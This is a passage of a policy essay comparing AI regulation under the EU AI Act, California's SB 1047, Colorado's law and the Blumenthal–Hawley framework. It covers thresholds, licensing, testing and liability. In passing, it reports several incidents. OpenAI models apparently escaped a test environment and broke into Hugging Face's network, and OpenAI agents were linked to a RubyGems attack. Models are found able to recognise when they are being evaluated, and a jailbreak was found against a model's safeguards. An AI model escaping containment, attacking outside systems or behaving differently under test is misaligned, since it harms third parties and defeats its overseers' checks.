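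The review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to any change. The Commission's page on the model duties still gives the threshold as 10^25 and describes it as "currently under review".

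The Commission has reason to raise the threshold because more and more models pass 10^25, but it also has reason to lower it because smaller models keep getting more capable. Raising it to 10^26 would release GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption and leave DeepSeek-R1 even further outside. The Commission could raise the threshold and designate dangerous small models one by one, which is probably the best use of its powers. It would then rely on officials' judgment for the cases that matter most, and companies near the threshold would lose some of the certainty that made a number attractive.

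### Colorado's attempt to regulate uses

Colorado adopted rules that took account of the setting four months before Newsom asked for them. Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, applied to AI that made a "consequential decision" about a person or was a substantial factor in one, regardless of the model's size. These decisions concerned education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

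The law combined SB 1047's legal standard with much of the EU Act's subject matter. Developers and the companies that used their systems would have to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. An employer with a hiring tool would also need a risk management policy and a yearly assessment of the tool's impact. The employer would have to tell applicants about the tool and let rejected applicants appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Blumenthal and Hawley had asked for notice and human review in similar situations.

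Polis had doubts when he signed, and asked legislators to improve the law before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes, and at a special session in August 2025 they moved the date to 30 June 2026, which gave them another regular session to rewrite it. In December 2025, President Trump criticized the law by name in an executive order against state AI regulation. CSIS notes that the order also set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Virginia's legislature had passed a similar bill earlier in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

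Regulation by use has a political weakness that Newsom did not mention. SB 1047 would have imposed its main duties on a few very rich developers, while Colorado's law reached employers, lenders, landlords and insurers, including many that did not think of themselves as AI companies. Employers with fewer than 50 workers could avoid some of the duties. The EU ran into a similar problem, and its 2026 amendment delayed the rules on high-risk uses but not the duties for models, as National Law Review reports.

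### What would settle the question

A legislature cannot use measurements to decide whether to worry first about rare catastrophes or everyday unfairness. Whether compute is a good enough proxy for catastrophic risk is a more factual question. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training compute thresholds are effective only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and models below the threshold remain harmless.

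The first condition would fail if developers learned to spread a large training run over many small clusters. SB 1047 counted all the computing used to train a model, so the developer would still have had the same duties. But the bill required customer checks only for clusters above a certain size. Operators of smaller clusters would not have had to ask who was renting them, which would have made it easier for a developer to hide.

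To check the second condition, somebody would have to run the same tests for dangerous abilities every year on models above and below a compute threshold, and measure how much later the models below it gain those abilities. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations is the first to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The threshold is a good filter if models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations take ten years to offer the same help, but if they take one year, it works for only that long.

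The EU Act will produce only half of this evidence. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must evaluate them for systemic risk, but developers of smaller models mostly do not have to, so the Commission will learn least about the small models that worried Newsom. The Commission could have some of these models tested. If it then designated one as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, Newsom's prediction would have come true, but the EU Act would also have shown that a law with a compute threshold can deal with such an exception.

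## Whether a regulator must approve a model, and which regulator

Identifying dangerous models is of little use unless someone can act on the finding. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June, and in April its own testers find that it can break into the control systems of power stations. The company adds safeguards, judges them sufficient and keeps its release date. An official who disagrees would have quite different powers under the three plans.

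### Who can stop a model, and when

If the license in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework is a true permit, the oversight body could stop a release by not acting, because the company would need its approval. It is less clear how the body could refuse or revoke a license, since the senators gave no grounds for refusal and did not mention revocation. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office lets the body audit "companies seeking licenses". Read literally, that power would end once a company got its license. The senators probably didn't mean this, since they also wanted companies to report incidents and mentioned "oversight body enforcement" in another pillar. A bill would have had to define the audit power explicitly.

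Under the EU Act, a company can release a model unless the European Commission steps in. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and then, under Article 93, ask the company to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. A request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model only has to meet the general condition that it be "necessary and appropriate". A company that ignores a request risks a fine.

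Before the Commission acts, the AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, *Article 93* lets the Commission make the offer binding and close the matter. The preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, also gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance law, including a hearing before the decision, except in urgent cases. These steps are fair to the company, but the Commission would struggle to complete them between April and June.

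On 11 September 2026, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. A recall would have little effect on copies people had already downloaded.

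Under SB 1047, California's attorney general would have had to find out about the problem and then go to court. The developer could submit its compliance statement as late as 1 July, a month after release. Before then, the attorney general might hear from a whistleblower or ask for the unredacted safety protocol. The bill would also have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but a worrying test result might not count as one.

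Wiener's earlier text would have let the attorney general ask a judge to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The final text provides only for "injunctive or declaratory relief", for any violation. Legislators had dropped the most drastic order but, at least on paper, made an ordinary injunction easier to seek.

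| | Who decides | If nobody acts by 1 June | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, read as a permit | The oversight body | The model stays unreleased | Unclear, since the senators mentioned no appeal |
| EU Act | The Commission | The company releases it | Negotiate, offer commitments, go to the EU's courts |
| SB 1047 | A judge, if the attorney general sues | The company releases it | Argue its case and appeal |

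The third column matters most when the evidence about a model is unclear, as it usually is, because it shows whether the model can reach the public before the doubt is resolved.

### Why ask first

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave the fullest early argument for acting before a model is released. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after a model is already in use, and that developers find it hard to make a released model reliably safe. Models also spread, because people can copy, steal or download them. Once a dangerous model's weights are on the internet, the developer can't recall it the way a manufacturer recalls a faulty toaster, so the problem should be caught before release.

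They wanted safety standards, registration so that governments could see what companies were building, and some means of enforcement. Licensing was the strictest one they considered, and they acknowledged its drawbacks, including the risk that companies would capture the regulator. According to CSET, its executive director made a similar suggestion that June, telling the House Science Committee that the country might need a new agency "to license AI software".

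People who favor licensing often compare AI with drugs, for which the United States introduced approval in stages. In 1937, an American company dissolved an antibiotic in a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. It had broken no safety law, because none required it to test the product. Officials could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could go ahead if the government didn't object within 60 days. In 1962, Congress began requiring the government to approve a new drug before a company could sell it.

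A middle position between a register and a permit could give a regulator 60 days to review a model, after which the developer could release it unless the regulator had blocked it. This would prevent a slow or understaffed agency from halting the industry, though it might let a dangerous model through because nobody had time to review it. One of the bills now before Congress would work roughly like this.

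The comparison with drugs and aircraft is weaker on what the regulator examines. A company applies to sell a drug for a particular illness, tries it on people who have that illness, and compares them with patients who don't receive it. A general-purpose model has no single use that can be tested this way. Aircraft inspectors also have a great advantage because they know what a crash looks like and have spent decades studying the causes.

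### Cheap models, missing experts and incumbents

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing would fail because the cost of training a capable model was falling quickly and the knowledge was widespread. If a government refused a license to an honest company, they argued, somebody else would soon build the same model. They preferred to strengthen defenses where attackers would strike.

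They were right about the cost, as DeepSeek-R1 showed two years after GPT-4. Supporters of licensing can reply that a two-year delay is useful. When Anthropic found in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview was extraordinarily good at finding security flaws, it limited access to about 50 organizations, and to about 200 from June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Defenders could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted this kind of defense, but it depended on Anthropic holding the model back, which it did without a license requiring it. A less cautious company might not have done so, but a license would have required it to.

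Narayanan and Kapoor also worried that licensing would leave everyone dependent on a few companies' models and exposed to the same weaknesses. This concern seems to deserve more attention than it gets. If thousands of products use one model, a single flaw or government order affects all of them.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha and colleagues (2023) questioned whether an agency could carry out disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Licensing requires an agency to decide who needs a license, write criteria that experts accept and hire people who can apply them, and they doubted that the US government could do these things. Registration is easier, but a list of models doesn't make anybody safer unless officials know what information to request and how to use it.

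How serious this is depends on how many models need a license. An agency that licensed only frontier models might make 10 or 20 decisions a year, which seems manageable. Under Blumenthal and Hawley's wider scope, it could by now face hundreds of applications. Licensing only frontier models would largely resolve Guha and colleagues' objection about staffing, but not their objection about criteria.

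Another concern is that large companies would welcome a license because it keeps small ones out. If testing and legal fees for an application came to $2 million, they would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million model and 40% to the cost of a $5 million one. In June 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that the call was probably motivated by both safety concerns and business interests, since such reviews favor well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

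Exempting smaller models would help, and a compute threshold does this almost automatically. The exemption wouldn't help a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders, because the newcomer would face the same examination with less experience of passing it. But in 2026 government approval hurt Anthropic and OpenAI most, which doesn't fit the idea that it favors incumbents.

### Approval without a statute

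Mythos alarmed the Trump administration, which had until then opposed most AI regulation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of an executive order would have made government review mandatory, and a later one would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump abandoned that draft in May.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the government helps choose those partners. Under section 3(c),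 nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to require Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, meant for the public. For one company, this amounted to a licensing requirement. It didn't strictly contradict the June order, though, because Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorizes and doesn't affect powers under other laws.

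Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, and some of its own employees were foreign. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans whom the directive did not mention, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable.

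Anthropic and the department negotiated in private for 18 days. The department let selected organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved, but said this should not become "the long-term default".

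On 3 August five Democratic senators complained to the administration about its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They accepted that the security concerns may have been real, but worried that customers who can't predict whether an American model will be available next month will choose a Chinese one. They reported that shares in one Chinese lab roughly doubled after the June directive, although a share price is weak evidence of what customers will do.

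The senators asked which law the administration was relying on, what standard a model had to meet, which officials decided, how a company could present evidence or appeal, and what would get a restriction lifted. A licensing statute has to settle these questions, but the Blumenthal–Hawley framework also leaves most of them open.

The administration finished designing its voluntary testing program by its August deadline but did not disclose its contents, Fortune (2026) reports. By the end of September, the administration seemed to have changed course again. Six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee it all. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

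In October he created the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. On 3 December its members met the six companies, and the White House announced that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), so each company can presumably hire an auditor it likes. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory NSA reviews, argues that outside testers can help but can't replace the government because they lack the capacity and security clearances, MeriTalk reports.

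In four months, the administration disclaimed licensing, imposed something very similar on one company, approved that company's model and endorsed self-policing. The June directive shows that officials can act faster without a new statute. The Commission almost certainly could not have completed its procedure in an afternoon. But officials had to use an export control, which is designed to govern who gets a technology, to address a complaint about how well Fable's safeguards worked.

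The usual debate about licensing looks slightly out of date, because American officials can already stop a model if they are determined to. Congress is partly deciding whether they should have to follow rules when they do. In 2024 Anthropic was uneasy about letting California's attorney general seek an injunction before any harm had occurred. After the directive, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one new licensing bill as in effect formalizing what the administration already does.

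### Can tests support a yes or a no?

Even a clear process would need a basis for its decisions, and the dispute over Fable is discouraging on that point. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Then a government partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, found what it considered a jailbreak. Anthropic said this essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

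Officials thought this was serious enough to suspend the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models could find them without any trick. More testing might not have settled the dispute, since the two sides disagreed mainly about what standard a model should meet. Anthropic suspects that every developer's model would fail if the standard were that nobody can get past its safeguards. Fable may well have passed, at least on Anthropic's description of the evidence, if a model fails only when it adds to what people can already do with other models.

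Tests are also better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If testers get a model to break into a replica of a power station, they have shown that it is dangerous, but if they try for a month and fail, they may have missed something. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons, though it had not established that the model would. That was a sensible decision for a developer, but it is hard to see how an examiner could have marked the result as simply a pass or a fail.

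Models may also recognize when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave better during it, but a regulator deciding whether to approve the model would also want to know how it behaves in real use.

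In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network, according to the U.S. Senate letter. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), from the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, describes what appears to be the same incident. It identifies the company as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and reports that for several days nobody identified OpenAI's model as responsible.

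A license for release would have come too late to prevent this. SB 1047 banned using dangerous models internally but exempted "reasonable evaluation", which is what OpenAI was doing. The bill's requirements that developers secure a model before training it and be able to shut it down would have been more relevant. A license to develop a model, which WIRED understood the senators' plan to require, would also have been more relevant.

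A regulator could license AI models without being certain they are safe. Drug regulators already approve products they are unsure about, with conditions such as further studies. An AI regulator could refuse a model when a test demonstrates a dangerous ability that the safeguards plainly don't contain, and otherwise approve it with initial limits on who can use it. Present tests seem good enough for that, but they aren't good enough to certify that a model is safe. A regulator that did so would give the public the "false sense of security" that Newsom complained about.

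### Who should decide

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted a new, independent body to make these judgments. It would also have reported on AI's economic effects, such as lost jobs, which is an unusual task for a safety regulator. Its staff would have had to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, because the senators were worried about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. They were also worried about the "revolving door", through which officials leave for jobs at the companies they used to inspect. An examiner who hopes to work for an AI company may be reluctant to refuse its model.

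Most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. The EU's AI Office has benefited from such industry experience. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that one of its early safety recruits came from Google. A rule strict enough to prevent every conflict of interest might leave the agency without anyone who could understand the test results. It would then have to rely on the developer's explanations, which is another kind of regulatory capture.

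As a second precaution, the senators suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too. If the federal body became too friendly with the industry, states such as Texas or California could still sue. Companies would dislike this because a state could sue them even if they had satisfied the federal body.

California's proposed regulator shrank as SB 1047 went through the legislature. In the March 2024 version, the Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, advised the attorney general on violations, written safety guidance, set standards for accrediting outside assessors and published anonymized incident reports, but it would have had no power to license anyone. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also lists drafting model jury instructions for cases brought by injured people, a duty that shows how much the bill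 relied on courts.

The enrolled bill replaced it with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board would have approved another agency's thresholds, auditing rules and guidance, and the attorney general would have handled enforcement. The governor would have appointed five members, including one from the AI industry, one from the open-source community and an expert on weapons of mass destruction. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so an employee with shares in a frontier developer would have been ineligible, and the industry seat would presumably have gone to someone from a smaller company.

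This arrangement would have been inexpensive and fairly hard for companies to capture, but it would have left the attorney general's lawyers to judge technical evidence with little permanent help. Anthropic had argued that an inexperienced new state agency might require the wrong things. But someone in the government would have needed to read the protocols, and even an inexperienced specialist seems preferable to a busy prosecutor for that work.

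The EU's AI Office is the only one of the three overseers that exists. It directly supervises developers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office also oversees AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee other AI systems, so the company in Milan would mostly deal with Italian officials about its hiring tool.

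Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It used the mildest of these powers first. Later that month it sent formal questions to developers of some of the most advanced models, about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq as 29 August.)

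The EU's AI Office has few people for this work. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). The two units that enforce the rules and examine the most advanced models had 71 people in total when enforcement began, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Epoch had counted 33 models above the EU's threshold by mid-2025, so 71 people would be about two per model. If GovAI's forecast of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 is right, the larger staff would have between roughly one official per model and one for every three models.

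Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise models by 2030. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). These would help it decide what to investigate. An agency that steps in only when something seems wrong can manage with fewer people than one that must approve every model, which is an advantage of the EU's approach over a broad license.

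The AI Office isn't independent in the sense the senators intended, because it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. Most of the leading developers are American, so a decision to recall one of their models could easily become part of a trade dispute, whatever the safety unit thought of the evidence.

Conflict-of-interest rules don't help much with this kind of pressure, because it comes from politicians, not companies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that giving the government a role in choosing trusted partners, as the June order did, could lead to "weaponization" against companies that had fallen out with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon for labeling it a supply-chain risk. An agency that can refuse a license would give a president even more power to punish a company.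 The usual protection is to give an agency's leaders fixed terms and limit the reasons for dismissing them. California's board members would have had no such protection, since whoever appointed them could have removed them at will. Blumenthal and Hawley called their body "independent" but did not say who would appoint its leaders or could fire them.

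## Who pays when AI causes harm

An oversight body may approve a dangerous model by mistake or never examine it. If the model then harms people, somebody has to decide who pays.

A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist may have to pay twice. He owes the state a fine, which he would owe even if he had hit nobody. The cyclist has to claim compensation separately and show that he caused her injuries. If he is a foreign diplomat, his immunity may prevent her from suing him, however carelessly he drove.

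People often mix up fines, compensation and immunity when they talk about making AI companies "liable". A large fine may deter a company without compensating its victims. If a company loses its immunity, victims still have to win a case under some other law to get compensation.

### The framework's accountability pillar

Blumenthal and Hawley covered liability in three sentences. In the text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, they ask Congress to let both the oversight body and injured people take action against AI companies. People could sue, through a private right of action, when a company's models breach their privacy, violate their civil rights or cause other "cognizable harms", meaning harms that courts recognize. In *Oversight of AI* (2023), the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that this could lead to a wave of lawsuits.

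The senators did not say whether victims would have to prove that a company had been careless (negligence) or only that its product was defective and the defect caused their harm (strict liability). They also did not suggest amounts for fines or damages.

Blumenthal and Hawley were more definite about the abuses they wanted Congress to ban directly: sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference. The Senate passed a bill on sexual deepfakes, the DEFIANCE Act, in July 2024, but its sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Election interference is much vaguer, and a ban would have to allow satire and ordinary campaigning.

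### Section 230 and what chatbots write

The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Under this 1996 law, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provides. If a man posts a lie about his neighbor on Facebook, she can sue him but not Meta. But if a chatbot makes up the lie, it is much less clear that somebody else provided it.

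The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out the arguments for and against immunity. Many courts ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In a housing discrimination case, for example, Roommates.com had immunity for what users wrote in an open text box, but not for search and email tools it had designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

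One view is that a chatbot's developer helps create its output, because the chatbot composes its own sentences and sometimes states things that nobody has ever written. The other view is that a chatbot, much like autocomplete, only predicts likely words from a user's prompt and other people's text. Two trial courts have found search engines immune from defamation claims over the search terms they suggest. The Congressional Research Service expected Section 230 protection to depend on the product and the claim. The first view seems stronger when a chatbot invents a criminal record than when it quotes a web page. Reason reports that Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks the law does not protect chatbot output.

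Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill on AI liability in June 2023, nearly three months before they published the framework. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023), Section 230 would not have limited a lawsuit or criminal charge if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by an online service. Services would have kept their protection for removing objectionable material in good faith.

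This wording is broad. If a social network used generative AI to accurately translate a user's defamatory post, it might lose its immunity for a lie that the user wrote. A coalition including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned Senate leaders that the bill would threaten free expression and content moderation (Akin Gump, *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230*, 2023). Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent in December 2023, but Ted Cruz of Texas blocked it, as any single senator can (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023).

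The question has become somewhat less urgent since then. Fortune (2025) reports that the chatbot company Character.AI tried several defenses against a lawsuit but did not claim Section 230. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the company go ahead. But the law is still unsettled. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes differing decisions by one federal court in California. The court found that X kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts, but that Meta might lose immunity if its AI tools had changed advertisers' content enough.

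### Fines and compensation in the EU

The EU AI Act has detailed rules on fines and leaves compensation to other laws. A company that uses or sells a banned kind of AI can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For developers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine these developers for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, even if no one has been harmed.

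Victims will mostly have to rely on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market from that date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Germany published its law in October. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland still had no public draft on 4 December, although its government had indicated that it would meet the deadline.

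The directive treats software, including software used over the internet, as a product and AI system providers as manufacturers (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026). Their liability is strict, so a victim has to show a defect but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). A company that breaks the EU Act's safety rules could therefore have to compensate victims as well as pay a fine.

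The directive also makes cases easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a judge can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, unless the company shows otherwise. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that judges in Germany will also be able to order disclosure from suppliers and from the authorities that inspect products.

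Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for property or data they use only for work, or for purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses that their own AI agents cause, and the directive would not change that.

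A manufacturer also has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might use this defense for a dangerous ability that no existing test could have revealed. Member states can remove it under certain conditions. Finland doesn't allow it and Germany mostly does, so a developer could be liable for the same model in one country but not the other.

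The directive does little for a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool, because she has no injury or damaged property. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped people like her. She would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

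Members of the European Parliament now disagree about whether to bring back AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Italy has introduced its own rules through a decree in force since 30 September 2026. People harmed by AI can get evidence disclosed, benefit from a presumption about causation and claim directly from the company's liability insurer (Mondaq, *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*). They may therefore find it easier to win a case in Italy than in Spain.

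### Penalties under SB 1047

Only California's attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking SB 1047's safety rules. Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, the attorney general could have sought civil penalties, damages, punitive damages and legal costs. The penalties would have gone into a state law enforcement fund. Legislators did not explain whose losses the damages would cover or how the money would reach victims.

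SB 1047 would have given injured people no new right to sue over its safety rules, but it would have preserved their existing rights. They could still have sued a developer for negligence, and the bill might have helped them, because California courts can presume that someone who broke a safety law was negligent.

For a first violation, SB 1047 would have capped the penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for any later violation at 30%. Because of the bill's cost threshold, the cap for a first violation would always have been above $10 million for a model trained from scratch. The cap would not have risen with the harm, and a developer that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would have faced a lower one.

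Wiener narrowed these penalties in August 2024. Earlier versions of the bill let the attorney general seek them even if a violation had not hurt or immediately endangered anyone. Under the final text, the violation had to cause death, injury, property damage or theft, or create an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer skipped most of its tests and nothing bad happened, it would probably not have paid a penalty, although the attorney general could still have sought an injunction. The harm did not have to be a "critical harm", though, and a single injury caused by the violation would have been enough.

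SB 1047 would also have made it harder for companies to avoid paying. A developer could not have used a contract to shift its liability under the bill onto customers. If a group of companies had arranged its corporate structure to escape liability, a court could have held all of them responsible. The rule on contracts would be useful now. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

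### A $600 million blackout

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model that meets SB 1047's other threshold as well. It skips some of the tests in its own safety protocol and releases the model, and hackers use it to shut down a regional power network. The damage comes to $600 million:

- $50 million in injuries and damage to people's homes and belongings
- $150 million in damage to businesses' equipment and stock
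- $400 million in sales that businesses lost while the power was off

The company has an annual turnover of €10 billion.

| | Maximum fine or penalty | What victims could claim | What they would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | No figure | Compensation for "cognizable harms" | Unclear, since the senators chose neither negligence nor strict liability |
| EU | €300 million | Up to the $50 million under the directive, and anything else under national law | Under the directive, a defect, damage and the link between them |
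| SB 1047 | $15 million for a first violation, $45 million for a later one | Whatever existing California law allows | Usually carelessness or a defect, and that it caused the harm |

California's maximum penalty would have been 2.5% of the damage for a first violation and 7.5% for a later one. The EU's maximum is around twenty times California's lower figure because it depends on the size of the company rather than the cost of the model. For a startup with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the fixed maximum of €15 million would apply. California's attorney general could also have sought damages on top of the penalty.

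Lost sales are the largest part of the damage and probably the hardest to recover. The EU directive excludes them. In 2019, California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a gas leak in Los Angeles could not recover purely financial losses from the gas company for negligence. Anyone turning the Blumenthal–Hawley framework into a bill would have to decide whether such losses count as "cognizable" harm.

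The company would also argue that the hackers caused the damage. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable when a hacker exploits a weakness in its product. Here, however, the hackers used the product to attack something else. A court would have to decide whether a model that helps people do this is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and the answer is hard to predict.

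### Can lawsuits replace a license?

Liability has advantages over licensing. Officials don't have to predict which models will be dangerous, harmless models don't wait for approval, and companies have a reason to look for risks that no regulator has thought of. Liability can also compensate victims, which a license can't. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September 2026 that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles of liability to new situations (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

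But victims need to know whom to sue. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code, to pause new signups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names, Dickinson Wright reports. OpenAI has said it is investigating. An attacker using a downloaded model might leave no such clue. The EU's presumptions about defects and causes help a victim only once she has found a defendant. Liability alone is therefore not enough. Lawmakers can also require developers to make their models' actions traceable before any harm occurs, as SB 1047 would have done.

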